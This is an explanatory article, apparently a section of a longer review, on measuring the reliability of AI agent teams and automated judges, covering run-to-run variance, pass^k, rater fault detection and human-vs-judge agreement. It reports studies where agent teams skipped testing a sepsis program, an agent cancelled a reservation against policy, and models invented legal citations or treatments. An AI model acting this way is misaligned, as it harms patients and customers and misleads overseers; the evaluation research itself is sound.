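Team X is consistent from run to run but scores lower in scenario 2. Team Y does equally well in both scenarios on average, but its score can change by 20 points from one run to the next. The first runs alone aren't enough to tell the teams apart.

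An average can hide complete failures. Suppose one system scores 120 every time, while another scores 150 in four runs out of five and 0 in the fifth. Both average 120. Someone who tries each system once has an 80 percent chance of concluding that the second is better by 30 points.

### How many clean runs are enough

If a team produces an acceptable plan with probability p, and its runs are independent, the probability that k runs all produce acceptable plans is pᵏ. With p = 0.9, five plans will all be acceptable 59 percent of the time, and ten only 35 percent.

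Researchers don't know p, so they have to work backwards from the runs they have seen. If the failure rate is f, the probability of ten runs without a failure is (1 − f)¹⁰. This equals 5 percent when

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

So a team that fails about a quarter of the time still has a 5 percent chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. Ten clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Lower limits need many more runs:

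| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Total rating time with two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8 to 10 hours |
| 30 | 9.5% | 25 to 30 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 49 to 59 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 249 to 299 hours |

The times assume that each rating takes 25 to 30 minutes, as in the TeamLLM study. Showing that one team fails less than 1 percent of the time would take about as much work as scoring all 300 responses in that study.

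GPT-5's team never scored below 130 in its ten scenarios. If any score under 100 counts as a failure, the team had no failures, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Even this limit assumes the ten scenarios are a random sample of the tasks people will give the team.

### Measures of consistency

The standard measure of repeated success comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a set of customer-service tasks. Its designers defined pass^k ("pass hat k") as the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a task has c successes in n runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

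pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 3, this is 56/120, or 47 percent.

An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming tasks, where engineers can run tests on several attempts and keep one that works. It is less useful for customer service, where the system gets only one attempt at a request such as a refund.

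*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports an early result from τ-bench. GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25 percent of the tasks. If it had the same 61 percent chance of success on every task, the formula pᵏ would put the second figure at only 2 percent (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must have succeeded nearly always on some tasks and rarely on others, and the easy tasks kept the figure for eight attempts up.

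In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found the same pattern in 60,000 traces of agents that fix software bugs. They ran each of twelve setups ten times on the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4 percent of tasks on average. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 88 and 0.5 percent.

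Bjarnason and colleagues also found that an agent's overall score depended on which run they looked at. A setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then tried a different solution.

A stable overall score can also hide many changes on individual tasks. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice with the same prompts. It solved 88 the first time and 91 the second, but 15 individual results changed. Six tasks went from solved to failed, and nine went from failed to solved.

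This variation can be mistaken for an agent's effect on the results. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a model team that diagnoses rare diseases, in which some agents start work only after another has ranked the possible diagnoses, so removing them can't affect the ranking. Yet when the researchers removed these agents one at a time and reran the system on 624 patients, the share of patients whose top-ranked diagnosis was correct changed by up to 2.4 percentage points. Someone who didn't know how the team worked might have thought the agent that writes up the results was making the diagnoses worse.

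Other systems vary less. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, repeated the whole test three times for two models. The success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points, and the models kept the same order. This is good evidence that one run can be enough to compare two systems' averages if the test has many tasks and the gap between the systems is large. It doesn't show that the agents succeeded on the same tasks each time.

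Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task to measure their consistency. A task's consistency score is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Over that period, accuracy improved much more than an overall score that combined consistency, robustness and predictability.

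More recent agents still vary between attempts at the same task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analysis tasks with several stages, gave each agent three attempts per task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly at least once on 54 percent of the tasks, but in all three attempts on only 31 percent. On another group of 18 tasks, it never succeeded. Its results there were perfectly consistent but not dependable, so a consistency score should be reported with a success rate.

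An engineer can learn more from a list of results for each task than from either number. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. If an agent solves a task only in some runs, it can do the task but doesn't always, so clearer instructions or a final check might help. It may need a better model or different tools for tasks it never solves.

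To apply these measures to rated plans, researchers have to define success, such as a total of at least 100 from both raters. They also have to separate changes in the system from changes in the scoring. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, scoring the same recorded runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points, about as large as those between fresh runs, even though a language model did the scoring. To check for this with human raters, whose agreement is often only moderate, a second pair could score some of the same plans. Otherwise, a team that writes equally good plans every time may look inconsistent because its raters score inconsistently.

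### Plans that nobody carries out

The TeamLLM raters had no results to judge by, so a system could get a high rating every time and still produce plans that would fail.

Kimi-k2's plan for the microplastics scenario contains plenty of convincing detail. According to the plan, a 30-day trial with 100 kilograms of nanosponges will show at least 70 percent less microplastic in plankton, the underwater robots will produce 400 litres of diesel a day, and corals will spawn 30 percent more by 2028. The raters had no way to check these figures. But the rubric gives up to 10 points for development, and its highest level is for a structured plan with more detail than who, what, why and how. One rater gave the plan 8 points for development and the other gave it 4.

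Three of the plan's four funding sources already add up to its million-dollar limit, which leaves nothing for the fourth. The raters could have checked this, but people who read a plan for its ideas may not add up the budget.

Researchers can test whether ratings predict results by carrying out the rated ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas for research on language models. Experts in the field had written some of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated the ideas without seeing any results.

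Si, Hashimoto and Yang then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

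These are the average scores out of 10:

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas had a statistically significant lead over the human ideas on every quality. Afterwards they were behind on every quality, but the human ideas' lead was not significant when each idea was counted once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. It does show that the AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ideas, and that they had been overrated when the ideas were judged alone.

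The first ratings also hardly predicted which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be moderately positive. Disagreement between reviewers would also lower the measured correlations, because different panels gave the two sets of scores. Still, these results provide very little evidence that experts can tell from a description which ideas will do well.

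The reviews help explain why. Reviewers of the bare ideas often assumed that the experiments would succeed, and hardly anyone mentioned missing comparisons or high computing costs. One reviewer was impressed that an AI idea included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for this. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. When Si and colleagues left out the six ideas in which an automatic evaluation had replaced a human one, the AI ideas still lost significantly more points.

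The study covers one kind of research and one model from 2024, and newer models may well have ideas that hold up better when carried out. The study also compares AI ideas with human ones, whereas the TeamLLM study compares models with models. If a team's plans and a single model's plans fell short of their ratings by the same amount in practice, the ratings would still rank them correctly. But nobody has tested this for TeamLLM, and a team with a role devoted to unconventional ideas might fall further short than a single model with duller ones.

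These concerns matter less when a task requires only a good plan. A town council, for example, may want eight ideas to discuss at its next meeting and will discard most of them. Raters are then judging nearly the same thing the council wants. Dependability is also less important, because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, an inconsistent suggestion is merely annoying if a person reviews it before anyone acts on it.

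This reply works best for qualities that a reader can judge from the page, such as clarity or variety. Novelty doesn't seem to be one of them, since the AI ideas' novelty scores fell by a full point after the experiments. If the council picks and funds one of the eight plans, somebody will have to find out whether it works.

### Faults that raters miss

Raters can also miss faults that are visible in the text. If they catch a fraction d of the faulty plans, and never flag a sound one, then

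observed failure rate = d × true failure rate

Suppose raters find a serious fault in 6 percent of a team's plans. The true share of faulty plans is 10 percent if raters catch 60 percent of them, and 20 percent if they catch 30 percent.

Missed faults also weaken the conclusion from ten clean runs. If raters find no fault in ten plans, the share of plans they would fault over many more runs could still be as high as 26 percent. If they catch only half of the faulty plans, the true failure rate could be as high as 52 percent.

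Faults that raters miss can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a single model writes plain plans, 10 percent of them faulty, and raters catch 80 percent of the faulty ones. A team writes long, polished plans, 15 percent of them faulty, and raters catch only 40 percent of those. The raters will report faults in 8 percent of the single model's plans and 6 percent of the team's, even though more of the team's plans are faulty.

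There is some evidence that polished writing can hide faults from raters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, and part of the exam was writing a legal judgment. The judgments were well written and formally correct, and at first they seemed legally valid even to the expert jury. On closer reading, the jury found that none of the models had written a consistent judgment based on the right provisions, and that some had cited laws that don't exist. A rater's first impression may therefore be much less trustworthy than a careful second reading.

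Raters are sometimes too tired to read a response twice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and reported that the mental effort was overwhelming. A TeamLLM rater who has ten responses to score, at almost half an hour each, might well take similar shortcuts.

Experts miss mistakes in other people's writing too. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that two language models checked recently published cancer guidelines and found mathematically invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of tumour stages, all of which human reviewers had missed. Doctors rely on these guidelines, and the reviewers presumably knew the subject far better than the TeamLLM raters knew marine chemistry.

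However, experts can do well when the text is short and the facts are at hand. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six doctors edited discharge documents that a model had drafted. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. That would make d about 0.83, but one mistake is hardly enough for an estimate.

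Researchers can measure d by planting faults. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification that contained three planted faults. All three noticed an ethical problem with hidden surveillance. Only the programmer noticed a security hole or any part of a contradiction about how the system would process data. Three people are far too few to estimate d, but the result suggests that it depends on the kind of fault and on what the rater knows.

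If planting faults isn't practical, two raters working separately can provide a rough estimate of the share of faults a rater catches. Suppose one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first rater found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests the first catches about 60 percent of faults and there are about 20 in total. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because some faults are hard for everyone to see. In the microplastics example, both raters gave the condition in the problem statement full marks despite its invented figure, so comparing their scores would not have revealed it.

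### What the agents failed to check

The answer may also give little sign of how carefully the team worked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where carelessness could hurt people. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

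The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same model. The manager split the program into eight parts, one for each programmer. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models.

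To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' transcripts. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. The Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Each programmer tended to finish its own part and leave the rest to others. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

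Across five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. When a statistical model accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. This fits well with the explanation that these behaviours account for the gap, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The explanation works less well for a second task, a program that recommends news articles. There the same behaviours accounted for only 16 percent of the single agents' lead, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

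A rater who read each programmer's part of the sepsis program might have found nothing wrong with any part. Running the whole program on test patients shows that it misses cases, and reading the transcripts shows that nobody checked. A TeamLLM rater can't run an action plan or read the transcripts behind it. If the Implementer approved the nanosponges without considering what two tons of them would do to fish, the finished plan might look the same as if the Implementer had considered this carefully.

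The experiments also cast some doubt on critics as a safeguard, because having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. TeamLLM's two critics comment on the Plant's draft, but neither can change the final answer. They may still do more good than critics did in the experiments, since writing a plan is very different from programming.

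Ratings can reflect poor conduct when it is visible in the answer and the rubric covers it. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims such as avoiding sanctions. A language model rated the proposals for ethics, and teams of Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower than a single copy. The closest criterion in TeamLLM is humaneness, worth 5 of its 186 points.

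Srinivasan and colleagues ran most setups about 30 times and reported the tenth percentile as well as the average. A tenth of runs score at or below the tenth percentile, so it shows how bad the poor runs are. It would also be useful for rated plans. In the earlier example of two systems that both average 120, the tenth percentile would be 120 for the first and 0 for the second.

### Comparisons and weak steps

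Collecting one response per scenario is a sensible way to compare average quality, because luck in individual runs partly cancels out over ten scenarios. If raters score every condition the same way, their scores can show which system writes better plans on average for scenarios like these.

Step scores can also show where a system is weak, sometimes very clearly. Llama 4 Scout got 4 of 30 rankings right. If those rankings count as independent attempts, its true success rate at this step is probably between 4 and 31 percent. Showing that a system can be trusted with a step takes dozens of successes, far more than the few failures needed to show that it can't.

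An engineer who finds a weak step can test it separately. They could save Llama 4 Scout's answers to the first four steps and have it repeat only the ranking, hundreds of times if necessary. A simple program, rather than raters, could check whether each column contains every number from 1 to 8 exactly once. People who know the subject would still need to judge whether the rankings make sense.

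## Expert ratings as the yardstick for automated judges

Measuring how often a team writes a bad plan can take hundreds of human ratings, and few researchers can pay for that many when each takes nearly half an hour. Many instead use an automated judge, a language model or agent that scores the work. In the simplest version, researchers give a model the task, the answer and the rubric, and it returns a score with a reason. Sun and colleagues labelled most of their puzzle conversations this way.

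Researchers check an automated judge by having people score a sample of the same answers and calculating how often the judge agrees with them. Whether that rate is good depends on how often two people agree with each other on the same question. Agreement of 80 percent would be excellent if two people agree 75 percent of the time, but poor if they agree 99 percent of the time.

### The human ceiling

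Agreement between people is therefore the usual standard for a judge, and researchers call it the human ceiling. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, define it for pass-or-fail questions. Let H be a person's verdict and R the judge's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge's agreement with people is the average of

1 − |H − R|

over all pairs of one person and one run of the judge. The ceiling is the same average over pairs of two people.

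An automated judge can exceed the "ceiling" set by how often human raters agree with each other. Suppose three raters each give the right verdict 85 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 74.5 percent of the time. The majority of the three is right 93.9 percent of the time, so a judge that is always right would agree with the majority that often.

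| Compared with the raters | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A judge that is right 85% of the time | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| A judge that is always right | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| One of the three raters | 74.5% | 87.3% |

A perfect judge would agree with each rater more often than the raters agree with each other. But a judge only as good as one rater would also appear better than the raters, by 80.7 to 74.5 percent, if researchers measured the judge's agreement with the majority and the raters' agreement with each other. If researchers instead compared everyone with the majority, an equally good judge would look worse than the raters, who would reach 87.3 percent because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

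*SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains a judge of synthetic speech, uses this last comparison and reports that one rater matches the panel's majority 85.8 percent of the time. It presents the figure as context, "not as a strict upper bound". A fairer test would leave one rater out of the panel, then compare both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters.

If an automated judge beat the ceiling in a fair test, that would show it predicts a typical panel's verdict better than one person does. It wouldn't show that the panel is right, since the judge may have the same weaknesses as the raters, such as favoring long plans.

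### Agents as judges in 2024

Zhuge and colleagues built an early judge that could look for evidence. Their "Agent-as-a-Judge" maps a software project's files, finds and reads the ones that matter for a requirement, and then decides whether the software meets it. They compared its verdicts with the consensus that their three evaluators had reached on the DevAI tasks. These results are for judges that also had a record of each system's actions:

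| System judged | Plain model judge | Agent judge | Average evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 68.9% | 92.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 71.9% | 86.6% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 70.8% | 90.2% | 85.7% |

The agent judge matched the consensus about 90 percent of the time and the plain judge about 70 percent. The plain judge's result for MetaGPT is worse than it looks, because MetaGPT met so few requirements that a judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have matched the consensus 78 percent of the time.

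The agent judge also did better than the average evaluator, even though the evaluators had produced the consensus themselves. However, one evaluator pulled the average down, and the judge roughly matched the other two. A majority vote of the three evaluators was clearly better than the judge, at 94 to 95 percent.

Most of the improvement came from finding the right evidence. For OpenHands, a version of the judge that only answered questions matched the consensus 65 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 76 percent with a map of the project, 82 percent when the judge could read files, and 90 percent when it could locate the relevant ones. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake led to others.

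The agent judge cost about $31 and took two hours. The human evaluators took 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues priced at $1,297.50, or $15 an hour. The judge therefore needed about 2 percent of the money and time. Specialists usually earn much more than $15 an hour, which would make the saving larger.

### Pass-or-fail criteria

Two years later, judges are very good at checking facts against a detailed rubric. MKA contains 200 professional tasks, such as assessing which council buildings suit solar panels, with an average of 71 criteria each. The judge can view the finished document as a page and run code to inspect spreadsheet formulas. The criteria state the expected values, so the judge doesn't have to solve the task itself.

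For each of 50 tasks, three experts independently graded the same piece of work. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8 percent of criteria, and the automated judge agreed with experts on 96.2 percent, a kappa of 0.91. Singh and colleagues describe this as 96.4 percent of the human ceiling, which is correct but flattering, because the judge disagreed with experts 19 times as often as experts disagreed with each other (3.8 percent of criteria versus 0.2 percent).

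At that rate, the judge would make two or three mistakes on a typical task. If the mistakes are independent, it would grade only about 6 percent of tasks without a mistake. The mistakes matter little for a weighted total because they partly cancel out, and the judge's totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts'. They would matter much more for all-or-nothing success, which Singh and colleagues leave out partly because one wrong verdict can fail a whole task.

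The judge was also somewhat lenient. It passed 7.1 percent of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, but failed only 2.1 percent of those they marked as passed. For example, it sometimes gave credit when the correct value appeared somewhere in the document but the agent had committed to a different answer. If this leniency helped one model more than another, it could affect close comparisons, such as the one between the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, which were 1.4 points apart. The expert study covered only the more important criteria, so the judge may be more or less accurate on minor formatting.

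*iOSWorld* shows that a judge's accuracy can vary within one rubric. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, graded 128 attempts at phone tasks from screenshots and actions, and people graded the same attempts. Their grades always matched on whether the agent had tapped or swiped something. They differed on 13.9 percent of criteria about identifying or verifying information, 15.1 percent of those about reporting an answer, and 15.6 percent of a mixed group that also depended on meaning.

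There were only 29 criteria about taps and swipes, though, so the judge's true error rate on them could be as high as 10 percent. Each attempt also had only one human grader, so nobody can tell how many of the disagreements about meaning are the judge's mistakes and how many are cases where two people would also have disagreed.

The full GPT-5.4 agreed with the human graders less than the smaller Mini version did (a kappa of 0.51 versus 0.77) because it was too strict. It failed 27 attempts that the graders had passed and passed only one that they had failed.

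Some other studies do compare automated judges with people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two automated judges labelled how models respond when a user disagrees with them. Both did worst on the question that human annotators also agreed on least, so the question may have been ambiguous. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people agreed on 18 of 20 cases about whether a reply was too flattering, but all three automated judges agreed with people much less often, so ambiguity doesn't explain that result.

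### A reference built from the raters' own scores

Judges do worse when they have to grade quality. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, had two annotators grade 56 pieces of software from 0 to 2 on eleven qualities, such as readability and robustness. A third annotator then read both sets of grades and the reasons for them, inspected the software, and set a final reference grade. These are the average kappas, weighted by the importance of each quality:

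| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 0.341 |
| Annotators with the reference | 0.542 |
| Judge with the annotators | 0.144 |
| Judge with the reference | 0.173 |

The annotators agree much better with the reference than with each other because their own grades helped to form it. Suppose one gives a 1, the other gives a 2, and the third annotator reads both and settles on 2. One of the first two matches the reference, so their average agreement with it on that item is 50 percent. If two people agree on 60 percent of grades and a third always sides with one of them when they differ, their average agreement with the reference is 80 percent.

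The fairer comparison is 0.144 against 0.341, because the judge had no influence on the reference. The judge clearly does worse than the people in either comparison. It may do even worse on new software, because Shi and colleagues repeatedly revised its instructions to match the reference and appear to have measured agreement on the same 56 pieces.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the judge can partly replace people, mainly because it matched the reference 93.0 percent of the time on whether software was at least partly usable, compared with 92.9 percent for the annotators. This is good evidence that the judge can pick out unusable work, but not that it can tell adequate work from good work. Its kappa for robustness was exactly zero, as happens when a judge gives everything the same grade.

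The judge also agreed with the reference more than the annotators did on "feature richness", which covers useful extras such as a search function, but the kappas were only 0.135 and 0.123. Agreement was low because the third annotator had graded this quality much more generously than the other two.

### Choosing between research proposals

Plans and proposals are harder still to judge, since there is no software to run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for people.

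Baig and colleagues had to estimate the human figure because researchers hadn't all scored the same proposals. For each proposal in a pair, they used the score of a randomly chosen researcher who had not taken part in the discussion behind the label, and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. The two scores could come from a strict scorer and a lenient one. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

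Both figures apply to fairly clear cases. Researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only choices that the researchers felt strongly about and where the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Before any discussion or filtering, agreement was an estimated 53 percent. Researchers might therefore hardly agree on a random pair of proposals, which would leave an automated judge little agreement to match.

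The model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. It scored higher, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had a proper chance, because people spent only about ten minutes per proposal and the model couldn't search the web.

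A judge can also give realistic scores without being able to tell which proposals are better. If a panel scores most proposals between 5 and 7 out of 10, a judge that always gives a 6 will usually be close, but it won't help anybody find the best one. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found a milder version of this problem. Some judges came close to a human panel's average scores, but when they ranked proposals for the same research question, their rankings agreed with the panel's less than individual reviewers' rankings did. These judges were closest to people on detail and clarity, and further away on novelty and feasibility.

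Expert ratings can help close this gap if researchers use them to train the judge. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the best ready-made scoring model matched scientists' choices 49 percent of the time for novelty and 53 percent for feasibility. A model trained on biologists' ratings reached 69 percent for novelty and 62 percent for feasibility on ratings it had not been trained on. A judge can therefore learn to assess novelty to some extent, although someone has to collect many expert ratings first.

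### Four evaluators and 2,160 conversations

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied what happens when evaluators look at different evidence. He used tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline and shop customers under a written policy. Every one of 2,160 conversations went through four evaluations:

- The benchmark's answer key compares the final database with the correct one.
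- A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and decides whether it succeeded.
- The same model does this with the company's policy document.
- A simple rule checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether the agent made one.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice in 98.2 percent of conversations, but it agreed with the answer key in only 56.2 percent. It passed 92 percent of the conversations that the answer key failed.

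To find out which was right, Im and a colleague from the same organisation independently labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They then settled their differences in a meeting. These are the evaluators' rates of agreement with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations:

| Evaluator | Request handled correctly | Policy followed | Right decision on changing data |
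|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge without the policy | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The judge was hardly better than answering "yes" every time. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed all 11, probably because the conversations ended politely. The answer key and the simple rule both caught all 11.

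A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 bad conversations. When given the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. The document made this judge stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

The labels also exposed faults in the other evaluators. The answer key marked 9 of the 55 fully correct conversations as failures, so even a stored answer isn't always a safe substitute for people. The simple rule missed most cases in which the agent was right to make a change but made the wrong one.

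No evaluator did better than always answering "yes" when judging whether the agent had followed the policy. The two annotators also had trouble with this question, agreeing in 65 percent of cases at first and 74 percent after clarifying the definition, but kappa was still only 0.31. Im therefore declines to rank the evaluators on this question.

### Should judges replace raters?

The best argument for replacing human raters with an automated judge is that a judge can score far more work. In the TeamLLM study, fifteen raters could score one run per scenario, whereas a judge could score fifty, which would show how often each team fails. A single judge could also score every team and solo answer by the same instructions, which would remove the differences between lenient and strict pairs of raters.

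But a judge's biases don't cancel out across runs. If it overrates long plans, it will do so in all fifty runs, and more runs will only make the wrong answer look more certain. This is especially risky when evaluating model teams, which often write longer answers than single models.

Small changes in the scoring can also alter conclusions. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, used a strict automatic rule to decide whether an agent's action was equivalent to the expected one. Two reviewers also checked 200 actions by hand. Under the strict rule, two of the benchmark's measures had a correlation of −0.76 across models. Correction with the reviewers' labels weakened this to −0.24, and fewer than half of the pairs of models kept their order.

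A judge may work for one system but not another. The iOSWorld judge's kappa of 0.77 is for attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. On smaller samples, it fell to 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The case for replacing experts with automated judges is therefore strong for criteria such as whether a ranking grid uses every number once, and weak for originality or whether a plan would work. Low agreement among experts doesn't strengthen the case. If they can't agree on originality, an automated judge may give more consistent scores, but there is no good standard for checking them.

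### People for a sample, a judge for the rest

Researchers don't have to choose between the two. A judge can score everything while people score a random sample, and the sample can then correct the judge:

corrected average = judge's average for all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) in the sample

In a hypothetical example, an automated judge scores 100 plans by a team of models and 100 by a single model. Two expert raters score a random 30 from each group without seeing the judge's scores.

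| | Judge's average | Average correction | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 140 | −8 | 132 |
| Single model | 120 | −2 | 118 |
| Team's lead | 20 | | 14 |

The judge overrated both, but the team more. A single correction for all the plans would have left the lead at 20 points, so each condition needs its own sample.

At the pace of TeamLLM's raters, this would take 50 to 60 hours instead of 167 to 200, but it would add some uncertainty. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, having humans rate only a sample of the plans adds a margin of error of about 6 points to the lead. A poor judge would make the differences vary more, and at some point it would be better to ignore the judge and average the human scores.

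People should also look at disputed cases, where they are most likely to find mistakes. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of AI safety research, used one language model to sort papers and a second to check the sorting. When the two disagreed about whether a paper belonged in the study, human reviewers sided with the first model in 29 of 34 cases.

Checking disputed cases can't replace checking the random sample, because two models can make the same mistake. Suppose two judges agree on 900 plans out of 1,000 and disagree on 100. People check all the disputed plans and find that the main judge was wrong about 30. They also check a random 90 of the undisputed plans and find 9 mistakes, which suggests about 90 among all 900. About three quarters of the main judge's mistakes would then be in plans the judges agreed on.

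The two groups also need different weights, because each undisputed plan in the sample represents ten. The weighted estimate is 120 mistakes in 1,000 plans, or 12 percent, whereas pooling the checked plans without weights gives 39 in 190, or 21 percent. Im also weighted his 120 conversations, because he had chosen them partly by how the evaluators disagreed.

At least two people should score part of the random sample independently, and researchers should calculate their agreement before the raters discuss their scores. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models recognise physical dangers, does this with two experts, then resolves their differences to form the reference for its judges. When researchers change the model team or the judge, they need a new sample, because the old correction may no longer apply.
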